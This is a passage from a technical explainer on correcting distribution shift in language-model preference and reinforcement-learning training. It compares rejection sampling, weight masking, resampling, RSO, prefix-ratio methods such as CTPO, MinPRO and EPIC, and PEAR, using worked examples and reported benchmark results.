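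*Jackpot* applies the rule to single tokens in reinforcement learning. A small model writes the answers, a larger one trains on them, and the loss excludes rejected tokens. In simulations the rule kept over 90% of tokens. Chen and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Training stayed stable for up to 300 updates and worked about as well as training on the larger model's own answers, whereas training with truncated weights alone collapsed. Another component, which keeps training the small model to imitate the large one, may account for part of this result.

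That design doesn't work for old comparisons, because each label applies to a pair of whole completions. We don't know which one the labeller would have preferred with some of the tokens missing. If each token had a 90% chance of passing, all the tokens in a 500-token completion would pass with a probability of about $10^{-23}$.

### Masking weights outside a range

Masking sets a weight to zero if it falls outside a range and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The weighted data then follow $\pi$ restricted to the pairs whose weights are inside the range. If the developer also drops the weights and counts each remaining pair once, the data follow $\mu$ restricted to the same pairs.

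The lower limit does little harm, because $\pi$ rarely generates pairs with tiny weights. The upper limit removes the pairs whose probability increases most under $\pi$ relative to the old policy. With $V = 10$ and a range of 0.2 to 5, the mask keeps 12% of the old pairs, but 86% of the pairs that $\pi$ would generate have weights above 5 and would be excluded. Truncating weights at 5 instead keeps such pairs in the data at reduced weight.

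The reward model that misorders 10% of pairs with weights below 5 and 40% of pairs with weights above 5 has a true error rate of 36%. Masked weights give an estimate of 10%, while truncated and self-normalized weights give 22%.

A fixed range also discards long completions, since the spread of the log weight grows with length. The table gives the share of old pairs that survive, with $s = 0.1$:

| Filter | 100 tokens per completion | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
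|---|---|---|---|
| Keep with probability $\min(1, W/5)$ | 17% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| Mask outside 0.2 to 5 | 63% | 12% | 2.6% |
| Mask the length-normalized ratio outside 0.99 to 1.01 | 75% | 94% | 99% |

A dataset with equal numbers of pairs at each length would consist mostly of 100-token pairs after the first or second filter. If prompts call for answers of different lengths, the filter also changes the mix of prompts, which the correction was supposed to leave unchanged. Exact rejection with one bound for the whole dataset avoids this because it keeps the same expected share of pairs for every prompt.

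Masking the normalized ratio reverses the tilt and keeps almost all the long pairs. A surviving pair of 1,000-token completions can still have a true weight anywhere between about $2\times10^{-9}$ and $4\times10^{8}$. The mask can identify completions for which the two models' per-token probabilities differ unusually strongly, but it doesn't move the rest of the data towards $\pi$.

### Keeping what the current policy finds likely

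A simpler filter scores each completion by its log probability under the current policy and keeps the highest-scoring fraction. It needs no record of $\mu$, which makes it tempting for public datasets.

The filtered data follow $\mu$ restricted to completions that are likely under $\pi$. This restriction is wrong because it ignores how common those completions already were under $\mu$. Suppose a short stock reply has probability 10% under $\mu$ and 5% under $\pi$, while a more unusual reply has probability 0.01% under $\mu$ and 1% under $\pi$. The filter ranks the stock reply first, even though it is twice as common in the old data as it should be. The filter may drop the unusual reply, which is 100 times too rare in the old data.

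Raw log probability also falls with every token, so a threshold on it mostly selects short answers. Dividing by length removes this bias but raises the scores of predictable text, such as repetition and boilerplate. The filter can then favour completions more predictable than $\pi$'s typical samples, because sampling regularly picks tokens other than the most likely one.

Weighting by the probability alone has a related flaw, but Ackermann and colleagues found that it consistently improved DPO in their experiments. A likelihood filter might also improve DPO, but that improvement wouldn't show that the kept data follow the new policy's distribution.

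### Resampling in proportion to weight

Resampling builds a new dataset by drawing pairs from the old one with replacement, each with probability proportional to its weight. As the old dataset grows, the new one approaches a sample from $\pi$. Resampling doesn't require knowing $M$, and since every drawn pair counts once, no single gradient step is huge.

But resampling can only repeat existing pairs. In a typical dataset of 63,000 pairs with $V = 10$, the heaviest pair has about 8% of the weight, so it appears about 5,000 times in 63,000 draws. Roughly nine tenths of the original pairs don't appear at all. The new dataset is as large as the original, but it carries no more information than the self-normalized weights, and the random draws add some noise.

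Drawing without replacement avoids the duplicates but weakens the correction. The heaviest pairs leave the pool first, so later draws come mostly from the completions $\mu$ typically generates. If the developer draws until the pool is empty, the result is the original dataset.

### Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization

The best-known use of statistical rejection in preference training is Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO). Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* as an improvement on DPO. They argued that estimating the optimal policy $\pi^*$ properly requires comparisons between completions sampled from $\pi^*$, whereas DPO uses whatever pairs exist. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, so they approximated it.

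1. Train a reward model $r$ on the human comparisons.
2. For each prompt, sample 64 completions from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) policy, the model before any preference training.
3. Accept each completion with probability $\exp\big((r - r_{\max})/\beta\big)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among completions not yet accepted. Remove the accepted ones, recompute $r_{\max}$, and repeat until there are eight.
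4. Put the eight into four pairs, let the reward model choose the winners, and train on those pairs with a DPO-style loss.

The target is the optimal policy from DPO's derivation, with the SFT policy as the reference and the learned $r$ as the reward. Its ratio to the SFT policy is $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and dividing by the largest such ratio cancels $Z$ and gives the acceptance probability in step 3. The formula contains no token probabilities, so the ratio varies because of the spread of rewards, which need not grow with length. A larger $\beta$ makes the ratio vary less. At $\beta = 0.5$, the value in most of the experiments, a completion one unit of reward below the best has a 14% chance of acceptance, and one three units below has a 0.25% chance.

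RSO avoids the problem of completion-level ratios by choosing a target for which they are easy to compute. It uses the old pairs to train the reward model, not the policy, which learns from new completions with machine-made labels. The reward model therefore still has the errors that covariate shift causes.

The sampling is also only approximate, because the proof applies in the limit of infinitely many candidates. With 64, removing the best completions and lowering $r_{\max}$ makes the remaining ones more likely to be accepted, so the final eight include more ordinary answers than eight independent draws from the target would. The candidates were also sampled at temperature 0.7 with a top-k of 40, which tilts the result towards the SFT policy's most likely tokens.

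Liu and colleagues separated the effect of new completions from the effect of rejection by training three 770-million-parameter policies with the same loss, each on a different kind of pair. They used Reddit summaries and a dialogue dataset about helpfulness. A large language model compared each policy's outputs with reference texts, and human raters chose the best of the three policies' outputs.

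| Training pairs | Summaries: win rate, model judge | Summaries: humans' choice | Dialogue: win rate, model judge | Dialogue: humans' choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human comparisons (DPO) | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| New SFT completions, no rejection | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| New SFT completions after rejection (RSO) | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

In dialogue, most of the gain measured by the model judge came from the new completions and labels, before any rejection. Rejection mattered more for summaries. Human raters liked summaries from the model trained on unfiltered new completions less than those from plain DPO, but the model judge's ratings did not show this difference. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, rejection added 0.4 percentage points on summaries and 3.5 on dialogue.

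It is less clear that matching $\pi^*$ produced the improvement. A knockout tournament among all 64 completions, with no rejection and every match used as a training pair, reached 71.1% on summaries, close to RSO's 71.9%. Like RSO, the tournament concentrates training on high-reward completions, but it has no particular target distribution. In favor of matching, an acceptance rule with $\beta = 0.5$ scored higher under the reward model used in training than one with $\beta = 0$, which takes the highest-scoring completions.

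Most language-model papers use "rejection sampling" to mean that limiting case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as fine-tuning on the completions a reward model ranks highest, and notes that many prominent projects use it with little documentation. It is meant to improve completions and does not correct distribution shift. In experiments with written critiques, Song and colleagues found that keeping only successful second answers did worse than methods that also learned from the failed ones.

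Independent tests of RSO are scarce. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared it with a new method, DoRA, on dialogue data. With DPO-style training, RSO won 54.0% of comparisons and lost 8.5%, while DoRA won 58.5% and lost 9.5%. DoRA's developers ran this comparison, and DoRA addresses a different problem, the gap between synthetic responses and those people prefer. *Ada-RS* (2026) uses a similar acceptance step to choose DPO pairs by reward, so that a model learns when to reason at length and when to answer directly. It doesn't test whether rejection can correct for an outdated policy.

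### Filters for quality and for the size of the preference

Many filters for preference data select pairs with reliable labels or strong preferences, regardless of which model wrote the completions. For example, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train a reward model on all the data and use it to compute the absolute difference between the rewards of the two completions in each pair. They then train a second reward model on the pairs with the largest differences.

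The argument for this filter is label noise. GPT-4 judged 512 pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original labels 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, but less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest.

The mathematical argument for filtering out pairs with small reward differences is weaker. It uses the squared gap between the loss with one observed label and the loss averaged over many labels. If the preferred completion's reward is higher by $\Delta$ and the reward model gives the correct preference probabilities, the squared gap for one pair is $\big(\Delta/(1+e^{\Delta})\big)^2$. This is zero at $\Delta = 0$, peaks at about $\Delta = 1.3$ and then falls, so removing the pairs with the smallest differences doesn't always reduce this error.

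The filtered reward models were no more accurate on held-out comparisons, but the policies trained with them did better. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's preferred one 89.8% of the time when the filter kept 60% of the data, compared with 80.1% without filtering. With DPO, filtering raised the rate from 66.8% to 73.6%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Lin and colleagues picked the best of several shares of data to keep for each method. Results worsened when the filter kept less than about half of the data.

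Such a filter can make the distribution shift worse. Suppose again that half of the old cat answers contain a blunder and the new model almost never blunders. Half of the old pairs then have one answer with a blunder, a quarter have two and a quarter have none. The pairs with one blunder have the largest differences, so keeping the top half of the data keeps only those. This removes every pair without a blunder, which is the kind the new model almost always writes.

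*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also warns that if good responses are missing from the comparisons, the DPO loss doesn't directly train the model to make them more likely, however small the loss becomes. The paper recommends that filters keep high-reward responses well represented, in addition to keeping clear preferences.

Filtered DPO is more relevant to distribution shift because it compares the data with the current policy. It drops a pair when a reward model scores the preferred completion below a new completion from that policy. But it keeps higher-scoring completions however unlikely the policy is to generate them, so the remaining pairs still don't follow $\pi$.

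### Six pairs compared

Six invented comparisons about cats illustrate the differences. The log probability is the sum of both completions' log probabilities under $\pi$, and the reward difference comes from an earlier reward model.

| Pair | Content | Weight $W$ | Log probability under $\pi$ | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | two short answers, one blunder | 0.1 | −30 | 3.0 |
| B | two medium answers, one blunder | 0.2 | −70 | 2.5 |
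| C | two stock answers | 0.2 | −35 | 0.3 |
| D | two short, sound answers | 0.5 | −25 | 0.4 |
| E | two medium, sound answers | 1 | −90 | 0.8 |
| F | two long, sound answers | 4 | −400 | 0.5 |

If the reward model under test misorders C and F, each method gives a different estimate of the model's error rate. For the random methods, the last two columns give averages over many repetitions, pooling all the kept pairs.

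| Method | Pairs left | Share of F | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 | 17% | 33% |
| Full weights | worth 2.1 | 67% | 70% |
| Exact rejection, $M = 4$ | 1.5 on average | 67% | 70% |
| Resampling, six draws | 2.5 different pairs on average | 67% | 70% |
| Weights truncated at 2 | worth 3.0 | 50% | 55% |
| Keep with probability $\min(1, W/2)$ | 2 on average | 50% | 55% |
| Mask outside 0.2 to 2, weights kept | 4, worth 2.7 | 0% | 11% |
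| Top half by log probability | 3 (A, C, D) | 0% | 33% |
| Top half by reward difference | 3 (A, B, E) | 0% | 0% |

Exact rejection agrees with full weighting only on average. It always keeps F, and in 58% of runs it keeps nothing else, so the developer sees an error rate of 100%. Full weighting gives 70% every time because it calculates the proportions directly instead of leaving them to chance. But rejection saves computation, because the training program doesn't process pairs that would have had almost no weight. With six pairs the saving is trivial, but with 63,000 long ones it could be most of the computation needed for training.

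## Ratios over tokens and prefixes instead of whole completions

A completion's weight multiplies every term computed from it, even those that concern only its first few words. If a 500-token answer has a weight of 0.001 because of how it ends, its tenth token also gets a weight of 0.001. Most attempts to avoid this come from reinforcement learning on long answers. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, explain that such training relies on answers from earlier versions of the model because generating answers in large batches keeps the hardware busy.

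The alternative is to give each token its own weight. Define

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}, \qquad w_{1:t} = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k, \qquad w = w_{1:T}.$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the *token ratio*, $w_{1:t}$ is the *prefix ratio*, and $w$ is the importance weight of the whole completion.

Suppose answers to "Why do cats purr?" open with either "They" or "Purring". The behaviour policy $\mu$ opens with "They" 80% of the time and the target policy $\pi$ 50% of the time. Under both policies, the next token starts a mistake in 10% of answers that open with "They" and 40% of those that open with "Purring". The mistake rate is 16% under $\mu$ and 25% under $\pi$. Both policies give the same probabilities for the second token, so its token ratio is 1 and weighting by it leaves the estimate at 16%. The prefix ratio is 0.625 after "They" and 2.5 after "Purring", and weighting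 by it gives the correct 25%.

Siboni (2026) shows in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* that, for a language model, the product of earlier token ratios equals the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of reaching the current state, on every sample and not only on average. This holds because the state is the text so far, which records its own history. In many other reinforcement-learning problems, different histories can lead to the same state, as when a robot arm reaches one position by several paths.

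### Why later tokens add only variance

Let $g$ be any quantity that depends only on the prompt and the first $t$ tokens. The whole weight is the prefix ratio times the ratios of the later tokens. Given the first $t$ tokens, the later ratios have an average product of

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\prod_{k>t}\rho_k \,\Big|\, y_{1:t}\Big] = \sum_{y_{>t}}\mu(y_{>t}\mid x,y_{1:t})\,\frac{\pi(y_{>t}\mid x,y_{1:t})}{\mu(y_{>t}\mid x,y_{1:t})} = 1.$$

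Therefore $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,g] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w_{1:t}\,g] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[g]$, and both weights are correct on average. The later ratios still vary from sample to sample, however, and the variance of the whole weight is

$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = \mathrm{Var}(w_{1:t}) + \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[w_{1:t}^2\;\mathrm{Var}\Big(\prod_{k>t}\rho_k\,\Big|\,y_{1:t}\Big)\Big].$$

The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if the policies assign the same probability to every continuation that $\mu$ might generate after token $t$. Zhang and colleagues prove this for language models and use it as the basis for a training method called cumulative token policy optimization (CTPO). They credit the idea to Precup, Sutton and Singh, who introduced it in 2000 as per-decision importance sampling.

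Prefix ratios greatly reduce variance for early tokens, but the reduction shrinks to nothing by the last token. In the normal model with $s = 0.1$ and 500-token completions, weighting by $w$ leaves 0.7% of the sample usable for each term. With prefix ratios, the usable share is 61% at token 50, 37% at token 100, 8% at token 250 and 0.7% at token 500, where the prefix is the whole completion. The guarantee applies to each term separately. Training sums the terms, and because their errors are correlated, the variance of the sum may not fall by as much.

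### Which policy writes the rest of the answer

In reinforcement learning, the term for token $t$ is the gradient of $\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ times an *advantage*, which is the expected final reward after choosing that token minus the expected final reward before. Both expectations depend on which policy generates the remaining tokens. We write $A^\pi$ for the advantage if $\pi$ generates them and $A^\mu$ if $\mu$ does.

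Lei and colleagues show that prefix ratios combined with $A^\pi$ give the exact gradient of $\pi$'s expected reward. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, use $A^\mu$ instead and obtain an exact formula for how much better $\pi$ is than $\mu$. With $J$ for a policy's expected reward on a prompt,

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_{1:t}\,A^\mu_t\Big].$$

Neither result needs the ratios after token $t$, because an exact advantage already averages over everything that could follow.

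But developers rarely know the exact advantage. GRPO and its relatives instead use the finished answer's reward, relative to its group, for every token. That reward depends on the remaining tokens, and $\mu$ wrote them. Weighting such a reward by the prefix ratio therefore gives the average for answers that $\pi$ begins and $\mu$ finishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w_{1:t}\,R(y)\,g(y_{1:t})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y_{1:t}\sim\pi,\;y_{>t}\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\,g(y_{1:t})\big].$$

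The same calculation for other weights gives this table:

| Weight on token $t$'s term | Tokens before $t$ come from | Token $t$ comes from | Tokens after $t$ come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $\mu$ | $\mu$ | $\mu$ |
| token ratio, $\rho_t$ | $\mu$ | $\pi$ | $\mu$ |
| prefix ratio, $w_{1:t}$ | $\pi$ | $\pi$ | $\mu$ |
| whole-completion ratio, $w$ | $\pi$ | $\pi$ | $\pi$ |
| suffix ratio, $\prod_{k>t}\rho_k$ | $\mu$ | $\mu$ | $\pi$ |

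Suppose that after a first step in a maths problem, $\mu$ reaches the right answer 30% of the time and $\pi$ 80% of the time. With prefix ratios, that step is credited with a 30% success rate. Only the whole-completion ratio raises this to 80%, because it includes the later ratios, which are larger on continuations that $\pi$ is more likely to produce than $\mu$ is.

Zhang and colleagues prove that CTPO's weighting is unbiased if the advantage depends only on the prefix. Their training runs use the reward of the finished answer, so the proof doesn't cover them. The difference is small if $\pi$ and $\mu$ finish answers about equally well. The difference grows as the data ages, and older data needs the correction most.

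### Clipping the prefix ratio

The logarithm of a prefix ratio has a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt{t}$, so a fixed clipping range hardly affects early tokens and affects late ones often. Zhang and colleagues observed this on a 4-billion-parameter model. With a range of 0.5 to 5, up to 20% of late tokens fell outside and almost no early ones did. CTPO therefore uses the range

$$\big[e^{-0.025\sqrt{t}},\; e^{0.05\sqrt{t}}\big],$$

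which is 0.78 to 1.65 at token 100 and 0.29 to 12 at token 2,500. Between 5% and 10% of tokens then fell outside at every position.

Zhang and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems by writing and running Python code, in answers of up to 8,000 tokens. Over four competitions, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 51.4% with CTPO, 47.7% with GSPO and 43.2% with GRPO, which uses token ratios. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8% with CTPO, 55.5% with GSPO and 54.6% with GRPO. When they gave CTPO a fixed range instead of a widening one on the larger model, its average fell to 55.7%, about the same as GSPO's. The widening range therefore accounts for nearly all of CTPO's lead over GSPO on that model, but about three quarters of the benefit from widening came from one competition, AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

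### The minimum prefix ratio

Lei and colleagues consider the prefix ratio too unstable to use directly. Their method, MinPRO, multiplies the token ratio by the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens:

$$\min\Big(5,\;\rho_t\cdot\min_{k<t}\rho_k\Big).$$

This number multiplies the gradient of $\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ and the answer's advantage. Without the second factor, this would be the existing method CISPO, which truncates token ratios. The second factor is included because one very small ratio means $\pi$ would probably not have reached this point, so the tokens that follow should count for less.

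The minimum is a poor estimate of the prefix ratio. Almost every long prefix contains a token with a ratio below one, so the extra factor almost always lowers the weight. Even if many small increases have made a prefix 1,000 times more likely under $\pi$, MinPRO usually still reduces the next token's weight. The factor works more like a soft filter for sudden disagreements. After a token with a ratio of 0.01, every later token gets at most a hundredth of the weight its own ratio would give it.

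To test it on old data, Lei and colleagues held back each batch of answers for a fixed number of training steps, with 16 updates per step. They trained on 17,000 maths problems and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were:

| Delay | Age of the data in updates | GRPO | CISPO | M2PO | MinPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0–15 | 57.8% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
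| 2 steps | 32–47 | 46.4% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| 4 steps | 64–79 | 47.0% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

M2PO, a token-level method designed for old data, leaves out tokens that make training unstable. MinPRO beat it by 0.7 points with a delay of two steps and by 1.4 with a delay of four. On a 14-billion-parameter model with a delay of two steps, the lead was 0.5 points. MinPRO still performed well on even older data, scoring 57.2% when the answers were more than 250 updates old. Lei and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report scores on, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

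They also replaced the minimum with other summaries of the prefix, at a delay of four steps. The geometric mean of the token ratios scored 57.3%. The actual prefix ratio, truncated at 5, scored 52.7%, almost four points below CISPO, which ignores the prefix.

### Exact-KL prefix clipping

EPIC uses the prefix ratio mainly to decide which tokens to leave out. For a prefix ratio $r$, define $\phi(r) = r - 1 - \log r$. This is zero at $r = 1$ and grows in both directions. Since prefix ratios average one under $\mu$, the average of $\phi$ is exactly the KL divergence from $\mu$ to $\pi$ over prefixes of that length. EPIC computes the limits at token $t$ by solving

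$$\phi(r) = \frac{t\,\delta}{\bar p_t},$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that $\mu$ gave to the tokens so far, and $\delta$ is 0.0005 for the lower limit and 0.002 for the upper one. If $\bar p_t$ is 0.8, the limits are 0.69 and 1.9 at token 100, and 0.016 and 16 at token 5,000. When the answer has a positive advantage, tokens with prefix ratios above the upper limit stop contributing. When it has a negative advantage, tokens outside either limit do.

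EPIC weights each remaining token $t$ by the $t$-th root of its prefix ratio. At token 5,000, any ratio between those limits has a root within 0.1% of one, so EPIC leaves nearly all the remaining tokens effectively unweighted, much as GSPO does with whole answers. Its training update therefore differs from the exact correction that Li and colleagues derive. The update also differentiates only through the current token's probability, while the gradient of the exact formula would also credit the earlier tokens that led to a good position.

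Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on maths problems, with eight updates per batch and three runs per method. On four benchmarks, EPIC averaged 39.3%, CTPO 34.0%, GSPO 32.8% and GRPO 28.7%. But DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also uses token ratios and has a higher upper clipping limit, averaged 35.5%, which is higher than CTPO. When they used the prefix ratio itself in EPIC instead of its root, the score on AIME 2024 fell from about 33% to 31%, a small difference on a test of 30 problems. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of a prefix ratio alone doesn't explain EPIC's advantage and that the limits matter too.

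The policies in these runs stayed close together. In half of the training steps, the average absolute log prefix ratio was below 0.70, a factor of about two, even though answers were about 9,000 tokens long. In the normal model, this corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.01. An old preference dataset with $s = 0.1$ would reach the same drift within about 100 tokens.

### Flattening the prefix ratio

Siboni raises the product of the earlier token ratios to a power $\alpha$ and leaves the current token's ratio unchanged. At $\alpha = 0$ this is proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method that GRPO adapts, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the full prefix correction. Siboni calculated every average exactly for an invented language with four symbols and six-token texts. When the two policies were far apart, the full correction had no bias, but its mean squared error was 2.90, compared with 0.30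 for PPO. The lowest error was 0.20, at $\alpha = 0.25$.

Siboni also argues that the correction can help only if the reward is not decided until late in the text and depends on what came earlier. To test this, Siboni trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to fill in records with six slots. In one task, where the right final entry depended on the first entry, $\alpha = 0.1$ raised the average reward early in training by 6.7 percentage points over PPO and helped in all 16 paired runs, while the full correction gained only 0.1 points. In the other task, where only the final entry mattered, $\alpha = 0.1$ gained 1.9 points and PPO did better in half of the runs, while the full correction lost 4.4 points.

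The following table sets these results side by side. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Token ratios | Prefix ratio, at most clipped | Modified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 14B model | GRPO, 54.6% | fixed range, 55.7% | widening range, 58.8% |
| Lei and colleagues, 8B model, delay of 4 steps | CISPO, 56.6% | truncated at 5, 52.7% | MinPRO, 58.3% |
| Li and colleagues, 30B model | DAPO, 35.5% | CTPO, 34.0% | EPIC, 39.3% |
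| Siboni, 0.5B model, first entry matters | PPO, baseline | $\alpha = 1$, +0.1 points | $\alpha = 0.1$, +6.7 points |

Near-exact prefix ratios never beat the token-ratio method in the same row by more than about a point, and twice they did worse. Using prefix information in a much weaker or more selective form did help. This fits the arithmetic, since dropping the later ratios doesn't reduce the variance of the prefix ratio at the last tokens of a long answer.

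### Suffix ratios in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers by raising their log probability, and developers often follow it with reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEAR, a weighting method for the fine-tuning stage. Its sequence-level version gives every token the whole completion's weight. The default version gives token $t$ the suffix ratio, the product of the ratios after $t$, which CTPO discards. A block-level version gives all the tokens in a block one weight, computed from everything after the block.

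This looks like a mistake at first. The imitation loss at token $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$, so on unfiltered data from $\mu$ the suffix ratio would average one and leave the expected loss unchanged. However, the training data contain only answers with a verified correct result. Among the correct continuations of a prefix, the suffix ratio averages

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\prod_{k>t}\rho_k\,\Big|\,y_{1:t},\,\text{correct}\Big] = \frac{P_\pi(\text{correct}\mid y_{1:t})}{P_\mu(\text{correct}\mid y_{1:t})}.$$

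Suppose $\mu$ is a strong model that solves a problem 90% of the time after a clever first step, while the model being trained would solve it only 9% of the time after the same step. The clever step then gets an average weight of 0.1, so training concentrates on steps from which the trained model can finish by itself.

With exact weights, the sequence-level version is even closer to reinforcement learning. On verified data, its expected update is proportional to the gradient of $P_\pi(\text{correct})$, which is the reinforcement learning gradient when the reward is one for a correct answer and zero for any other.

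In practice, PEAR's weights are far from exact. PEAR clips each token's log ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3, clips the log of the final weight to between −10 and 5, and multiplies the weight by 0.999 for every remaining token. For example, if $\pi$ is a thousand times less likely than $\mu$ to produce a token, the log weight falls by 0.08 instead of 6.9.

In the maths experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote 100,000 correct answers. Four models learned from them and then went through identical GRPO training. Their average accuracy afterwards was:

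| Weighting during fine-tuning | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9% | 23% | 39% | 36% |
| token ratio | 10% | 18% | 38% | 30% |
| suffix ratio (PEAR) | 12% | 26% | 44% | 41% |

The poor results for token ratios make sense because, on unfiltered data, weighting each token by its own ratio trains the model to imitate its own next-token choices, so the expected imitation update is zero. Filtering for correct answers restores some signal, but not necessarily much.

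The largest reported gain was for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model, which averaged 39% after PEAR and GRPO, against 14% after ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO. Much of that gap may reflect a failed baseline, because the model given ordinary fine-tuning solved only 1% of AIME 2024 problems.

On logic puzzles, all three versions of PEAR beat unweighted fine-tuning. PEAR also worked when the denominator came from a model that hadn't written the data. The best substitute, with 32 billion parameters, matched the true behaviour policy on single-attempt accuracy. Developers who lack $\mu$'s probabilities may therefore still be able to use PEAR, but the result also suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on correcting the shift accurately.

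### Why preference losses need the later tokens

Prefix ratios are exact only for quantities that the first $t$ tokens determine. The Bradley–Terry loss compares two whole completions and has no separate terms for individual tokens, so correcting it requires the pair weight.

DPO looks more promising because its gradient is a sum over tokens. With $m$ for the DPO margin, the winner's implied reward minus the loser's, it is

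$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sigma(-m)\Big(\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big)\Big].$$

Each gradient inside the sums depends only on a prefix, but the multiplier $\sigma(-m)$ depends on every token of both completions. The sign of each term does too, because the labeller read both completions before choosing. At the start of training, when $\pi$ equals the reference model, $\sigma(-m)$ is 1/2 for every pair, but the later tokens still affect the sign through the label.

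Ignoring the later ratios can reverse the update. Suppose half of the old answers that open with "Purring" end in a blunder and lose, while the other half are sound and win. Let the multiplier average 0.2 for the winners and 0.6 for the losers, which DPO currently misjudges more. The old data then lower the probability of the opening, with a net multiplier of $0.5\cdot0.2 - 0.5\cdot0.6 = -0.2$. If only 1% of the new model's answers with this opening end in a blunder, the correct value is $0.99\cdot0.2 - 0.01\cdot0.6 = 0.19$, which raises the probability. The prefix ratio can't correct this because the good and bad answers share the same prefix and differ only in the later ratios.

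### What approximation remains possible

A developer can still weight each token's part of the DPO gradient by its prefix ratio and accept that the rest of each answer comes from $\mu$. This is reasonable if the two models differ mainly in how they open an answer, but a poor choice if the new model improves mainly by avoiding late mistakes.

The other completion in the pair causes a further problem because every term must include its full weight. The comparison of options below uses $s = 0.1$ and 500 tokens per completion, and averages usable shares over token positions.

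| Weight on a token's term | Usable share | What 63,000 pairs are worth | Distribution of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| pair weight | 0.0045% | 3 | $\pi$ writes both answers |
| prefix ratio times the other answer's full weight | 0.13% | 80 | $\mu$ finishes the answer containing the token |
| prefix ratio only | 20% | 12,500 | $\mu$ also writes the whole of the other answer |

Only the last option saves much data, but it changes which answers are compared. The token's gradient then reflects whether an answer begun by the new model and finished by the old model would beat one written entirely by the old model. Because each position has its own distribution of pairs, the combined update is no longer the gradient of the reweighted DPO loss, so training is not guaranteed to minimize that loss.

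As a compromise between these options, a developer could raise the later ratios and the other answer's weight to a small power, as Siboni does with the earlier ratios, instead of dropping them. That would keep part of the correction for late blunders but add variance. The experiments with CTPO, MinPRO, EPIC and Siboni's method all used rewards for single outputs, so they give no direct evidence about how well any of these approaches would work on comparisons.

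The prefix ratio is exact if the label itself concerns a prefix. Suppose labellers compared two candidate first steps of a proof without seeing the rest, and the loss scores only those steps. The pair weight then needs only the ratios up to the end of each step. For steps of 50 tokens with $s = 0.1$, 37% of the pairs remain usable. Datasets of whole answers don't contain such labels, and truncating the answers doesn't create them.

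### Token weights that measure reward

Token-level importance sampling for DPO (TIS-DPO), a method from 2024, has a misleadingly similar name. A winning answer can contain poor tokens and a losing answer good ones, but DPO treats all the tokens in an answer alike. TIS-DPO therefore weights each token's log ratio in the DPO margin based on an estimate of that token's reward. The estimate comes from two models, one more likely to produce preferred answers and the other more likely to produce rejected ones. A token counts as high-reward if the first model assigns it a much higher probability than the second does.

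TIS-DPO uses importance sampling to reweight the real dataset toward a hypothetical one in which the tokens of an answer are equally good. Neither model in its ratio has to be the behaviour policy or the target policy. If $\pi$ and $\mu$ are identical, the weights that correct distribution shift all equal one, but TIS-DPO's weights still vary from token to token. If $\pi$ writes one phrase ten times as often as $\mu$ and another a tenth as often, TIS-DPO gives both the same weight as long as their estimated rewards are equal.

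## Reducing variance with a second model or with learned features

Prefix ratios lower the variance by leaving out part of the weight. A developer can also keep the full weight and apply it only to the errors in a second model's predictions. This lowers the variance when the second model already predicts most of what the weighted data would show, because the errors are then small.

### Control variates

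A control variate is a quantity that has a known average and is correlated with the quantity a developer wants to estimate. If the control variate's sample average is too high, the estimate is probably off too, by an amount the developer can subtract.

The weights can serve as a control variate because they must average one. In the toy case with three answers about cats, the weights are 0.4, 1 and 2.5, and the weighted lengths are 4, 50 and 500 words. Suppose that ten completions from $\mu$ happen to include four short, three medium and three long answers, which is one long answer more than expected. The weighted average length is then 166.6 words instead of the correct 117, and the weights average 1.21. Subtracting a multiple $c$ of the excess gives

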